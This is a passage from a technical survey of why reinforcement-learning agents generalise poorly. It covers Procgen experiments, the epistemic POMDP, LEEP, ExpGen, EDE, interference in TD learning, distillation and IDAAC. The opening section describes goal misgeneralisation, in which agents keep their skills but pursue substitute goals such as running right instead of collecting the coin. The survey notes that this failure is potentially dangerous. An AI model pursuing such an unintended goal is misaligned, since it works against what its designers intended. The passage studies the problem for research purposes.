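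The agents still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They had learned something like "go right" instead of "get the coin". Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its capabilities in a changed environment but appears to pursue a different reward from the one it was trained on. They contrast it with a failure of capability, where the agent dies, gets stuck or acts aimlessly. They consider goal misgeneralisation potentially more dangerous, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can bring about far worse situations than an incapable one is likely to reach by accident.

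The agent in CoinRun was rewarded only for getting the coin, in both training and the test, so its failure did not come from rewarding the wrong thing. That problem did occur in Kangaroo, where the game's own scoring gave points for the fighting.

To make "appears to pursue" precise, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a path τ, the sequence of states and actions that the agent produces. One treats the agent as seeking some reward R, and the other treats it as a "device" d that follows a fixed rule without any aim:

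$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

Here η is the prior probability of each reward or device. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when reward in the new environment is low but the path is, on average, more probable under the goal-seeking explanation than under the device explanation.

The researchers checked the definition on a 20-by-20 grid, using paths they built to represent each kind of behaviour. The calculated probability of goal-seeking was 99.99% for paths that led straight to the goal's old location and 7% for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route. The calculation becomes intractable in larger games, so for CoinRun the researchers had to infer the goal from behaviour.

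They did this by making the wall at the end of the level passable. An agent whose goal was the wall should have stopped there, but in all 114 trials in which an agent reached the wall, it carried on through. PPO's value function gave its highest predictions just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. The policy and the value function had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin, even though the value function had helped train the policy.

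Agents can also learn substitute goals that don't depend on position. In a version of Procgen's maze game, the agent trained to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time. In a version of heist, agents earned reward only by opening chests, each of which used up a key, and in training there were twice as many chests as keys. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes they tried to reach the keys shown in the inventory at the top of the screen. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents tend to pursue a substitute goal when it is simpler to recognise than the real one, or when they meet it more often, as with the keys.

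More training levels alone do not fix this. An agent trained on thousands of levels can learn to run and jump well in new ones, but if the coin was always at the right-hand end, it can still go to the wrong place. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, agents missed it much less often, and doing so in a larger share of levels helped further.

### Do the agents fail to understand the game?

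Blüml and colleagues take failures on easier games as evidence that the agents choose the right actions for the wrong reasons. They conclude that, without suitable built-in assumptions and tests, "reward alone is not enough to build agents that truly understand". The scores support part of this conclusion, namely that a high score in one fixed game is poor evidence that an agent has learned the rule its designers intended.

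The agent may have learned everything its training could teach it. If the coin is always at the right-hand end, "go right" and "get the coin" earn the same return on every training level, as "always go down" and "go to the gold" could in the three-square game, so the training data does not favour the intended rule. Which rule the agent learns depends on which is easier to learn with its network and training algorithm. Langosco and colleagues describe the task as underspecified, and they regard goal misgeneralisation as unavoidable in such cases unless the algorithm's biases match the designer's intention. The same problem arises when a boxer is always one colour in training. For the yellow gem and the red line, neither choice is obviously correct, because the training reward did not distinguish between colour and shape.

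People face the same ambiguity, but they bring other knowledge to it. Someone who has played a few platform games expects coins to be worth collecting and a character to behave the same in a red shirt. The participants in the human study had also read the aim of their game. They therefore adapted better partly because of what they knew before they began. Delfosse and colleagues propose testing whether models with general knowledge of this kind, such as language models, cope better with changed games.

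Underspecification does not explain every failure, however. In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the cheese always in the top right corner, and in the test the agents went to that corner wherever the cheese was. The researchers then let the cheese appear anywhere within a small region around the corner during training. Going to the corner now missed the cheese some of the time, so it earned less reward than going to the cheese. The agents still relied on location until the region was quite large. In the chest game, too, collecting keys was never a perfect stand-in for opening chests.

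A fairer test of whether an agent can learn the intended rule would therefore train it on levels where the rival rules lead to clearly different rewards. Two ways to produce such levels are domain randomisation, which varies a game's appearance and physics during training, and minimax-regret training, which concentrates on levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return.

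## Why is generalising harder here than in supervised learning?

A supervised learner also has to generalise beyond its training data. Many rules fit a finite set of labelled photographs but disagree about new ones. Even so, a network that picks the most probable label each time usually does well on new photographs from the same source. The equivalent approach in reinforcement learning is to find the best policy for the training levels and use it on every other level. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that this can fail badly even when the new levels come from the same generator, because the approach does not account for what the agent does not know.

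### A hidden fact in a fully observed task

Their example is a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a map that shows exactly where the otters are. With enough practice, the robot can learn to read every training zoo's map perfectly. The map is then the better strategy in all of those zoos, so training to maximise return teaches the robot to use it. A new zoo's map shows the location just as clearly, but the robot may misread it. If it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, looking through the windows would work better, even though that was not the best strategy in any training zoo.

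The task is a fully observed MDP, since the map contains everything the robot needs. But many map-reading rules fit a limited set of training maps and disagree on other maps. The robot cannot observe which rule is correct, and its reward depends on the correct rule, so limited training makes the task partially observed at test time. Researchers call this uncertainty epistemic because it comes from a lack of data and would disappear with enough training maps.

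To make this exact, let M be a complete environment, including all the levels the agent has not seen. A prior P(M) gives the probability of each possible environment before training. The training levels provide evidence D, which rules out some environments and leaves a posterior P(M|D) over the rest. The epistemic POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a game built from this posterior. At the start of each episode it draws an M from P(M|D) and keeps it until the end. The full state is the pair (M, s), and the agent sees only s. A policy's return in this game is

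$$J_{\text{epi}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid D)}\left[J_M(\pi)\right]$$

A policy's expected return in the epistemic POMDP equals its expected return at test time if the prior is correct, that is, if the true environment is itself drawn from P(M). The posterior then gives the probability that each M is the true environment, so averaging the return over the posterior gives the expected test return. The best policy in the epistemic POMDP is therefore also the best possible policy for generalising from D. But nobody can write down a correct prior for a real video game, and the equality fails with a wrong one. The result also concerns an average over possible environments, and a policy with the best average can still do badly in the true one.

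### Guessing more than once

A guessing game shows how much the two recipes can differ. The agent sees a picture and has up to 100 guesses to name what it shows. A correct guess ends the episode. After a wrong guess, the agent loses 1 point and guesses again about the same picture. Suppose that, after training, the agent believes a new picture shows a coat with probability 0.8 and a T-shirt with probability 0.2.

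An agent that says "coat" every time makes no errors with probability 0.8 and 100 errors with probability 0.2, so it makes 0.2 × 100 = 20 errors on average. Guessing evenly at random is much safer. When each guess is right with probability q, the expected number of wrong guesses before the first right one is (1 − q)/q (the cap of 100 makes a negligible difference here). An agent that guesses this way has q = 1/2 whatever the picture shows, so it makes about 1 error on average.

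A memoryless policy, one that ignores its earlier guesses, can do slightly better by favouring the coat. If it says "coat" with probability q, its expected number of errors is

$$E(q) = 0.8\,\frac{1-q}{q} + 0.2\,\frac{q}{1-q}$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.8/q² = 0.2/(1 − q)², so q/(1 − q) = √0.8/√0.2 = 2 and q = 2/3. The expected number of errors is then 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.8. In general, the best memoryless policy chooses each label with a probability proportional to the square root of its posterior probability. Using the posterior probabilities themselves, 0.8 and 0.2, gives 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.0 expected errors, the same as choosing each label with equal probability.

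An agent that remembers its guesses can work by elimination. It guesses "coat" first and, if that is wrong, "T-shirt". It makes one error if the picture shows a T-shirt and none otherwise, so its expected number of errors is 0.2.

| Policy | Expected errors with one guess | Expected errors with up to 100 guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Always "coat" | 0.2 | 20 |
| Each label half the time | 0.5 | about 1.0 |
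| "Coat" two times in three | 0.4 | about 0.8 |
| "Coat", then "T-shirt" | 0.2 | 0.2 |

With one guess, the game is ordinary classification, and no policy does better than always naming the more likely label. With 100 guesses, that policy is by far the worst in the table. It would beat choosing between the labels at random with equal probability only if the agent were more than 99% sure of the more likely label.

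Standard algorithms nevertheless learn to repeat the first guess. In training the agent can learn the correct label of every picture, so its first guess is right and it earns the same return whether it would repeat a wrong guess or work by elimination. Every fully observed MDP has an optimal policy that is deterministic and memoryless, and Q-learning searches for a policy of this kind. Ghosh and colleagues confirmed this with DQN, which they trained on 10,000 pictures of clothing from the FashionMNIST dataset, with ten possible labels and a limit of 20 guesses. They put every possible guess about every training picture into the replay buffer beforehand, so that poor exploration could not explain the result. The DQN agent did as well in training as a variant that guessed at random after a first mistake and another that worked by elimination, but it did worse than both on new pictures.

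*Why generalization in RL is difficult* (Ghosh, 2021), a plain-language article on the same work, describes how this happens in a maze. An agent that misjudges the route and walks into a wall sees the same picture as before, so a deterministic policy repeats the move until time runs out. This may be one reason Keshari's agents did much better on new miner levels when they sampled their moves than when they always took the most probable one.

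Giving the agent a memory does not solve the problem by itself. Once the agent has mastered its training levels, it gets no more practice at recovering from mistakes, and it can use its memory to recognise individual levels instead. *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues, 2023) showed this by hiding the walls and the goal in Procgen's maze game. This left almost nothing on the screen to overfit to, and an agent could find its way only by bumping into things. An agent with memory learned to solve 85% of 128 training mazes, presumably by working out which of them it was in, but on new mazes it did about as well as random play.

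### Three results about the best policy

Ghosh and colleagues prove that a policy can be optimal in nearly all the possible environments and still do badly on average. Suppose the agent can either stay, which always earns 0, or switch. In the environment that is 99% probable, switching earns 1, and in the other, switching loses 199. "Always switch" is then optimal with probability 0.99, but its average reward per move is 0.99 − 1.99 = −1. Choosing at random between the two actions averages −0.5, and always staying averages 0.

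The best policy may even consist of actions that are wrong in every possible environment. In another example, two environments are equally probable and an agent can stay or switch in one of two ways. One way of switching earns 1 in the first environment and loses 2 in the second, and the other does the reverse. Each averages −0.5, so the best memoryless policy is to stay, although one of the switches is better in each environment. The same is true of looking through windows at the zoo. Combining the best policies for the individual environments could not produce such a policy, because none of them includes the action it needs. An agent that remembered rewards could do better, since it could work out from a single switch which environment it was in.

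Randomness helped in the guessing game, and many algorithms encourage it by adding a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its choices. In some problems with an unknown goal, this bonus produces exactly the right policy for one particular posterior, but in general it puts the randomness in the wrong places. Ghosh and colleagues show this with a tree of left-or-right choices. The reward is equally likely to be at the end of the all-left path or the all-right path, and any other path leads back to the start. The best memoryless policy chooses at random at the first fork and then keeps going the same way, so half of its attempts succeed. A fully deterministic policy can reach only one of the two ends. If the tree has ten forks and the agent turns the wrong way one time in ten at every fork after the first, 19% of its attempts succeed. With fifty forks, only 0.3% do. A good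 policy is random only where the agent is unsure, and a bonus that ignores the agent's uncertainty cannot arrange this.

All three examples are constructed, so they prove that these failures are possible and that the loss can be arbitrarily large, but not that the failures are common in games people care about.

### LEEP

To test the idea on real games, Ghosh and colleagues needed a stand-in for the posterior. Their algorithm, LEEP (linked ensembles for the epistemic POMDP), draws several random samples from the training levels, with replacement, so that the samples overlap but differ. Each sample represents one environment that the agent might be in. The algorithm trains a separate PPO policy π_i on each and combines them by taking, for every action, the highest probability that any of them gives it:

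$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\max_i \pi_i(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a'} \max_i \pi_i(a' \mid s)}$$

If every policy always chooses left in a given situation, the combined policy does too. If one policy always chooses right and the rest always choose left, the combined policy chooses each direction half the time, no matter how many policies choose left. The agent therefore acts randomly only where its policies differ.

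During training, each policy also pays a penalty for departing from the combined one:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi_i) = \mathcal{L}^{RL}(\pi_i) + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_s\left[D_{KL}\left(\pi_i(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid s)\right)\right]$$

The first term is the usual PPO loss, D_KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and α sets the size of the penalty. The justification is a proof that a single policy's return, averaged over the samples, is at least the average return of the separate policies minus a term that grows with their disagreement. If γ is 0.99, the bound multiplies the disagreement by more than 14,000 times the largest reward, but no return can exceed 100 times the largest reward, so the bound is informative only for policies that are almost identical. The experiments are better evidence for LEEP than the proof is.

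Ghosh and colleagues trained LEEP's four policies on 200 easy levels of each of four Procgen games with large generalisation gaps, and compared them with a PPO agent that had an entropy bonus. Both methods trained for the same total number of steps, and each experiment used five runs. LEEP scored clearly higher on new levels of maze, heist and dodgeball. In bigfish it matched PPO and varied less between runs. With only 50 maze levels, PPO's score on new mazes fell during training to below that of the random policy it had started from, while LEEP's did not. Training several policies without the penalty improved on PPO, but by less than the full method. Averaging the policies' probabilities was also worse than taking the maximum. Distral, an older method with a similar structure for learning several tasks together, sped up training but did not help on new levels.

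Zisselman and colleagues later ran LEEP's original code on all 16 games for 25 million steps. It beat PPO on new levels only in maze, heist and bigfish. In the other games, LEEP often did poorly even on its training levels. In starpilot, it scored 5.3 on them, while PPO scored 29.0. A likely reason is that LEEP divides the experience among four policies, so each gets a quarter of what a single PPO agent would.

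Their own method, ExpGen, extends the idea of acting under uncertainty. It trains ten ordinary PPO policies, plus one policy trained only to reach screens unlike those already seen in the episode. At test time, if enough of the ten agree on an action, the agent takes it. Otherwise, it explores for a random number of steps and then checks for agreement again. This works because exploring generalises much better than seeking reward. On maze with 200 training levels, the gap between training and new levels was 1.7% for the exploring policy and 38.8% for a reward-seeking one. ExpGen solved 83% of new mazes, against 56% for PPO and 66% for LEEP. Since the ten policies had ordinary PPO training, the improvement came from having several of them and from what the agent did when they disagreed. This is the best evidence that the argument of Ghosh and colleagues matters in practice, at least in mazes.

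### Places the agent never went

Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, attribute part of the problem to how agents gather data. A supervised learner is given its examples, whereas an agent sees only the states its own actions lead to. Once it has found a good route through its training levels, it mostly sees the states along that route. On a new level, it may start somewhere else or make a mistake that takes it off the route, leaving it in states it has learned little about.

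They demonstrated this on a grid of five by five squares. In training the agent always starts in the top left corner, the goal in the top right corner is worth 2, and each other step costs 0.04. In the test it starts in the bottom left corner. The agent uses Q-learning with a table, so no neural network is involved. Jiang and colleagues compared two ways of exploring, with 100 runs of 1,000 episodes for each of ten settings. One is ε-greedy exploration, DQN's method, where ε is the probability of a random action. The alternative is an upper confidence bound (UCB), which adds a bonus for actions the agent has seldom tried:

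$$a = \arg\max_{a'}\left[Q(s,a') + c\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N(s,a')}}\right]$$

Here t counts the steps so far, N(s, a′) counts how often the agent has already tried a′ from s, and c sets the strength of the bonus.

Both agents quickly learned the best route from the training start. From the new start, the UCB agent found the best route reliably, while the ε-greedy agent did much worse and varied widely between runs, even at its best setting, where it acted randomly nine times in ten. A seven-by-seven grid, in which wind sometimes blew the agent off course during the test, gave similar results. The learning method also mattered. Two methods that learn from whole episodes did worse than the UCB agent, but they beat ε-greedy Q-learning without any special exploration, probably because one-step Q-learning carries values back from the goal only one square at a time, as in the three-square game.

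The test start in this grid is a square that the agent could have visited in training. Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues call such states reachable in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024). They point out that an agent that had learned the right action in every reachable state would pass the test without generalising. A new Procgen level usually has walls or a background that no training level contains, so the agent could not have reached it by exploring during training.

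Weltevrede and colleagues argue that exploration can still help indirectly. In their example, the agent starts at one of the four ends of a cross and must move to the centre. Each of the four training levels has its own background colour and starting end, so along the best routes the agent can choose its moves from the colour alone. PPO learned all four levels perfectly but failed when the background was white. If the agent also visits the other ends in every level, each colour appears with all four correct moves, so colour no longer predicts which move is right. An agent trained this way coped with the white background.

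Exploration can also make an agent's value estimates less accurate. A bootstrapped target relies on the value of the next action, and an exploring agent reaches many states where it has hardly tried the action its policy would choose. In a game of four connected rooms, adding random moves to DQN's memory slightly improved its play on new levels but made its values less accurate. Weltevrede and colleagues therefore have the agent explore for a random number of steps before each training episode, discard those steps, and start the episode wherever the agent ends up. This improved play on new levels for both DQN and PPO.

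### Exploring by uncertainty in Procgen

Counting visits is impractical when almost every screen is new, so Jiang and colleagues built a version of the bonus for neural networks, EDE (exploration via distributional ensemble). It extends QR-DQN, a variant of DQN that predicts the whole distribution of the return as a list of quantiles instead of a single average. EDE has five output layers that learn separately from the same features. Where they disagree about the same quantile, the agent lacks data. Where they agree that the return could be high or low, the spread comes from chance, or from not knowing which level this is, and more visits would not reduce it. The agent explores only on the basis of the disagreement, σ_epi:

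$$a = \arg\max_{a'}\left[Q(s,a') + \varphi_k\,\sigma_{\text{epi}}(s,a')\right]$$

In Procgen, 64 copies of the agent gather experience at once. Each copy has its own exploration coefficient φ_k, so some keep exploring after others have settled on a good policy. Exploring based on both kinds of uncertainty gave significantly worse results.

Across all 16 games, EDE's median score on new levels was almost three times QR-DQN's. The table compares EDE with the earlier methods on six games, with every method trained on 200 levels for 25 million steps. The PPO, LEEP and ExpGen scores come from Zisselman and colleagues. Jiang and colleagues' PPO scores for these games differ from theirs by less than 1 point.

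| Game (new levels) | PPO | LEEP | ExpGen | EDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 5.6 | 6.6 | 8.3 | 3.4 |
| Heist | 2.4 | 4.5 | 7.4 | 1.5 |
| Miner | 7.8 | 1.1 | 8.0 | 0.7 |
| Bigfish | 2.9 | 4.9 | 6.0 | 22.1 |
| Dodgeball | 2.2 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 13.3 |
| Starpilot | 24.9 | 3.2 | 31.0 | 49.6 |

EDE did best in games of dodging and shooting, and worst in the mazes where hedging at test time helps most. In miner it hardly learned even the training levels, scoring 1.1 on them. In heist it scored 7.2 on the training levels, about the same as PPO, but still did worse on new ones. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the games where EDE fails need long-range planning, which remains difficult for methods that act directly on Q-values.

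The successes do not clearly show that unexplored states caused poor generalisation. EDE also raised the training score in bigfish from 9.2 to 27.5, so much of its advantage on new levels may come from learning the game better. Jiang and colleagues accept that both explanations could be true. They compared seven earlier algorithms, and in many of the games those with higher training scores also tended to score higher on new levels.

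They also tested whether partial observability was the cause, by giving a Q-network a label for its current training level. Its training scores did not improve, which is evidence against the idea that agents learn slowly because they cannot tell levels apart. The argument of Ghosh and colleagues still stands because it concerns new levels, where the agent would remain uncertain even if every training level were labelled.

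### Visual overfitting

The epistemic POMDP describes how an agent should act given its uncertainty. It doesn't explain why a network trained on a given set of pictures assigns a label 80% probability instead of 99%, or why it relies on the colour of a boxer's outfit. Both depend on the prior, which the theory takes as given. In a neural network, the prior is not stated explicitly but results from the network's design and training.

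These remedies don't detect every mistake of this kind. LEEP and ExpGen hedge when their policies disagree, but if the boxer has the same colour in all the training data, every policy can learn the same shortcut, and they will all agree on the wrong action. Exploration can break a link between colour and action only if the training levels contain exceptions to it, as in the example of the cross. The same limit applies to the coin that is always at the right-hand end in training. An agent that considered both possible goals would try both places when the coin moved, but nothing in its training levels would make its policies disagree.

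Results on Procgen suggest that this kind of overfitting matters more in some games than in others. IDAAC, a method that trains the policy and the value function separately and discourages the policy from using irrelevant features, scored 18.5 on new levels of bigfish, where the colours of the fish and the background vary. PPO scored 2.9 on bigfish, but the two methods both scored 5.6 on maze. When Zisselman and colleagues built ExpGen from IDAAC policies instead of PPO ones, it scored 18.5 on bigfish and 7.8 on maze, which suggests that IDAAC and ExpGen correct different faults. But EDE scored 22.1 on bigfish by changing how the agent explored and learned its values, without any technique aimed at appearance, so a high score on bigfish is not enough to tell which fault a method corrects.

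## How does learning from its own predictions change a network?

The features a network learns depend partly on its training targets. Unlike a classifier's fixed labels, bootstrapped targets contain the network's own predictions, which are badly wrong at first and keep changing as it learns. Researchers have linked bootstrapping to poor generalisation and to a gradual decline in the network's ability to learn anything new.

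An agent can generalise only if learning about one state changes its predictions for others. Researchers call this effect interference, whether it helps or harms. A lookup table has none, whereas a network usually has some, because all states share its weights. Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020), in *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, measure the effect for two states x and y by the inner product

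$$\bar\rho(x,y) = \nabla_\theta V(x) \cdot \nabla_\theta V(y)$$

where the gradient ∇V(x) lists how strongly V(x) responds to each weight. If the product is positive, an update that raises V(x) also raises V(y). This helps if both predictions were too low, and harms if V(y) was already too high. Interference can also make bootstrapping unstable, because an update may move its own target.

### Sharp differences first

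Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the order in which TD learning corrects its errors. They begin with a table, a fixed policy and equal updates for every state. Let P be the matrix of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state, R the rewards and V_t the estimates at training time t. With small updates, TD learning follows

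$$\frac{dV_t}{dt} = R + \gamma P V_t - V_t$$

The errors across all states form a pattern, which one can usually split into eigenvectors of P. An eigenvector with eigenvalue λ is a pattern with a special property: in every state, the average entry of the states that come next is λ times the entry of the state itself. If α(t) is the amount of one such pattern in the estimates and α^π the amount in the true values, then

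$$\alpha(t) - \alpha^{\pi} = e^{-t(1-\gamma\lambda)}\left(\alpha(0) - \alpha^{\pi}\right)$$

The error therefore halves every ln 2/(1 − γλ) units of time. At a learning rate of 0.1, one unit is about ten updates per state. Training on full returns, without bootstrapping, halves every error in 0.69 units. The table gives these halving times for γ = 0.99.

| λ | Error in the next state, on average | Halving time with TD | Halving time with full returns |
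|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The same | 69 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | Slightly smaller | 6.4 | 0.69 |
| 0 | Zero | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| −0.5 | Half the size, opposite sign | 0.46 | 0.69 |

The slow case occurs because the target has almost the same error as the prediction. If every prediction is 10 too low, every target is 9.9 too low, so the error used in the update is only 0.1. When λ is −0.5, a prediction that is 10 too low has a target about 5 too high, so the error used in the update is about 15.

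Suppose an agent moves back and forth between two squares and earns 1 each time it leaves the first. The true values of the squares are 50.25 and 49.75. Starting from zero, TD learning reaches estimates of 1.24 and 0.74 after two units of time. The difference between the estimates is almost exactly right, but their overall level is only 2% of the true level. The first square is really worth 1% more than the second, but its estimate is two thirds higher. Early targets therefore exaggerate the relative differences between neighbouring states.

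In supervised learning, a network tends to learn broad patterns first and exceptions later, which is one reason why stopping early can help it generalise. TD learning reverses this order, because its early targets largely lack the broad patterns, which carry most of what could transfer to unseen states. To fit targets that jump from one state to the next, the network has to respond to those states separately, and Lyle and colleagues argue that it continues to do so later in training. When they trained networks first on rapidly varying targets and then on a real value function, the networks fitted the training states but were inaccurate on states in between.

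The formula is exact only for a table. For a neural network, Lyle and colleagues derive an approximate correction for the finite size of each update. They acknowledge that part of this correction seems to encourage neighbouring states to move together, the opposite of what they want to explain, but argue that keeping states apart helps a network more when its targets are jagged. For networks, the evidence is therefore mostly experimental.

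### Networks that behave like tables

Lyle and colleagues measure how much a trained network generalises between states by sampling transitions and making one update on each, starting from the same weights every time. They record how each update changes every prediction in the sample, which gives a matrix. For a lookup table, only the diagonal entries are nonzero and the matrix has full rank, while a network with a single weight produces proportional rows and a rank of one. The "update rank" is the number of substantial independent directions in the matrix, so a high number means that the network memorises states one by one.

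DQN agents began with a low update rank on Atari games. In games with frequent rewards, the rank rose markedly within about five million frames, until the networks generalised less between states than they had with random weights. Without rewards, the targets contain no sharp differences, and the rank stayed low, as the theory predicts. C51, which predicts the whole distribution of the return, behaved like DQN.

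Bengio and colleagues had compared bootstrapping with supervised learning more directly. They trained networks to predict values from a fixed recording of an expert playing three Atari games, then checked how an update at one state changed the error at states up to 30 steps earlier or later. When the targets came from an already trained network, the update also improved predictions for neighbouring states, especially those within ten steps. When the network bootstrapped from its own predictions, this benefit was less than a tenth as large, and with some optimisers it was slightly negative. They also varied λ in TD(λ), a method that blends bootstrapped targets with full returns (this λ is unrelated to the eigenvalues above). The closer the targets were to full returns, the more alike the gradients of neighbouring states were. Since the recording stayed the same, this is good evidence that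 bootstrapping itself reduces sharing.

A small example from the same paper shows why. Suppose there are no rewards, γ is 1, and an update at one state changes the predictions at neighbouring states almost as much as its own. The predictions 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 along a path are each 1 lower than the next, so every update pushes all of them in the right direction. The predictions 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2 have errors of the same size but alternating sign, so any update makes half of them worse. In Ms. Pac-Man, DQN agents with high interference and many such sign changes scored much worse than the others. A network whose updates no longer affect neighbouring states avoids this harm but learns less from each experience. Alternating errors are also the kind with negative eigenvalues in Lyle and colleagues' analysis, so the two accounts are consistent.

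Outside TD learning, however, low interference is not a reliable sign of memorisation. Bengio and colleagues trained classifiers on photographs and house numbers, and also trained agents that saw the same pictures through a small window they could move before naming the content. With enough training data, low interference went with a large generalisation gap for agents that learned values, but with a small gap for the classifiers. Agents that learned a policy without a value function mostly showed no strong relation between interference and the gap. When the researchers pooled training sets of all sizes, the relation for value-learning agents was too weak to show a clear trend, and the size of the training set explained nearly all the variation in the gap.

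### Copying a finished policy into a new network

If the harm comes from early targets, a network that is never trained on them should generalise better. Lyle and colleagues tested this by distillation, training a new network to reproduce the outputs of an already trained one. The new network starts from random weights, and its targets stay fixed.

On four Atari games, researchers trained student networks on the output of DQN agents that had played for 50 million frames. Some students learned the teacher's Q-values, and others learned its choice of action. Both kinds changed their action less often than the teacher when the researchers added noise to the picture or blended two pictures. The students that copied actions were the most robust, and they matched or nearly matched the teacher's score in three of the four games.

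In Procgen, the teachers were PPO agents trained on only ten levels per game, and the students learned to match the teachers' action probabilities. Students did clearly better than their teachers on new levels of bigfish, caveflyer, chaser, climber and bossfight. Across the games, distillation narrowed the generalisation gap or left it unchanged. The students learned from their teachers' experience, with no further levels, so some of the teachers' weakness on new levels must have come from how the teachers learned.

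Lyle and colleagues attribute the benefit to both the absence of TD learning and the fixed targets. The experiment can't separate these causes, because a student, unlike its teacher, also trains on a finished policy's experience from the start. The benefit also varied widely between games.

### What a value prediction needs to know

In PPO, only the value function bootstraps, but it usually shares most of a network with the policy. Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this sharing harms the policy even if the value function learns perfectly, because predicting value accurately can require details that a good policy should ignore.

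In their example, two levels of the Procgen game ninja open with the same arrangement of player, bombs and platform, but one has a black background and the other a blue one. The correct move in both is to go right. A PPO agent needs 24 steps to finish the first level and 50 to finish the second, and the only reward is 10 at the end. With the experiments' discount factor of 0.999, the opening screens have values of about 9.8 and 9.5. Nothing in the visible part of the level explains the difference, so the network can predict it only by recognising the level, for instance from its background. If the policy uses the same features, it may come to depend on the background too.

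The value estimates of PPO agents trained on 200 levels appeared to reflect how long a level would last. In one level of the game Ninja, their estimates rose almost in a straight line as the agent approached the goal, while those of an agent trained on 10,000 levels did not. Raileanu and Fergus also found that, in most games, agents with less accurate value estimates scored higher on new levels. This second finding is weaker than it looks because they varied accuracy by changing the number of training levels. Training on more levels would raise both the value error and the score on new levels, even if neither affected the other.

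Cobbe and colleagues had earlier found that splitting the network in two made learning drastically worse, even on training levels, because the policy's own training signal is sparse and noisy and the value function had been supplying useful features. Raileanu and Fergus's method, DAAC, therefore gives the policy network a different second task, predicting the advantage of each action. An advantage compares an action with the agent's usual behaviour in the same state, so it depends much less on how many steps remain. A separate value network supplies the estimates needed to calculate the advantage.

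IDAAC, the full method, also trains a second program to tell which of two observations from an episode came first, using only the policy network's features. The policy network learns to make this impossible, so that its features cannot reveal how much of the level is left. It maximises

$$J = J_{\pi} + \alpha_s S - \alpha_a L_A - \alpha_i L_E$$

where J_π is PPO's policy objective, S rewards varied actions, L_A is the squared error of the advantage predictions, and L_E is small when the second program can only guess. The α's are fixed weights.

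With 200 training levels and ten runs per game, DAAC's average score on new levels was 162% of PPO's and IDAAC's was 164%. The difference between DAAC and IDAAC is well within the variation between runs, so almost all of the improvement over PPO came from the separate networks and the advantage predictions. The table shows how the improvement arose in different games.

| Game | PPO, training levels | PPO, new levels | IDAAC, training levels | IDAAC, new levels |
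|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bigfish | 9.2 | 3.7 | 21.8 | 18.5 |
| Plunder | 6.1 | 5.2 | 24.6 | 23.3 |
| Climber | 6.9 | 5.6 | 10.2 | 8.3 |
| Heist | 7.1 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Maze | 9.1 | 5.5 | 6.4 | 5.6 |

In plunder, PPO had almost no gap between training and new levels, so IDAAC's advantage came from learning the game better. In maze, the gap shrank from 3.6 to 0.8 because IDAAC did worse on the training levels, and it did hardly any better on new ones. Heist comes closest to the predicted result, since IDAAC did somewhat worse on the training levels and slightly better on new ones.

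Two further tests support the claim that predicting values does harm. One gave the policy network its own weights but had it predict values instead of advantages, and the other used a single network to predict both. DAAC did better than either on new levels of most games, though it also did better on training levels. Raileanu and Fergus say they have no firm theoretical reason why advantages work better. Lyle and colleagues' distillation experiments give some independent support, because students that learned advantages had a much lower update rank than students that learned Q-values, and still played well.

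Lyle and colleagues also measured PPO and DAAC agents on Procgen. In every game, DAAC's value network had a higher update rank than the networks that trained a policy, at least early in training. They interpret this as an effect of TD learning. But Raileanu and Fergus describe training this network on the discounted reward actually received. If the measured agents were trained this way, the cause may be value prediction itself. Training agents only on full returns could separate the two explanations. A shared network should then generalise better if early bootstrapped targets are the problem, but not if predicting values requires level-specific details.

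### Losing the ability to learn

Moving targets may also make a network gradually lose plasticity over a long training run, meaning that it can no longer learn something new as well as a freshly initialised network of the same design. This differs from forgetting because the network may still do its old tasks well. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (Lyle, 2022), a doctoral thesis that includes the work on update rank, treats memorisation caused by early targets as a subtler form of plasticity loss.

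In a typical agent, the training data changes as the policy improves, and the targets change as the value predictions change. Each change gives the network a slightly different task, which it starts learning with the weights left over from the previous one.

*Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues, 2025) identifies two traps that prevent further training from repairing a damaged network. The first arises because most networks use units that output zero whenever their input is negative. If a unit's input is negative for all the data, its gradient is also zero, so its incoming weights stop changing. In the second, two units have identical incoming and outgoing weights. They compute the same number and receive the same correction, so they remain identical. A layer of 100 units arranged in such pairs can do no more than a layer of 50. Joudaki and colleagues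 prove that ordinary gradient descent cannot leave either trap, and that the second holds even when the duplicated units' weights do not match exactly, as long as certain sums of them do.

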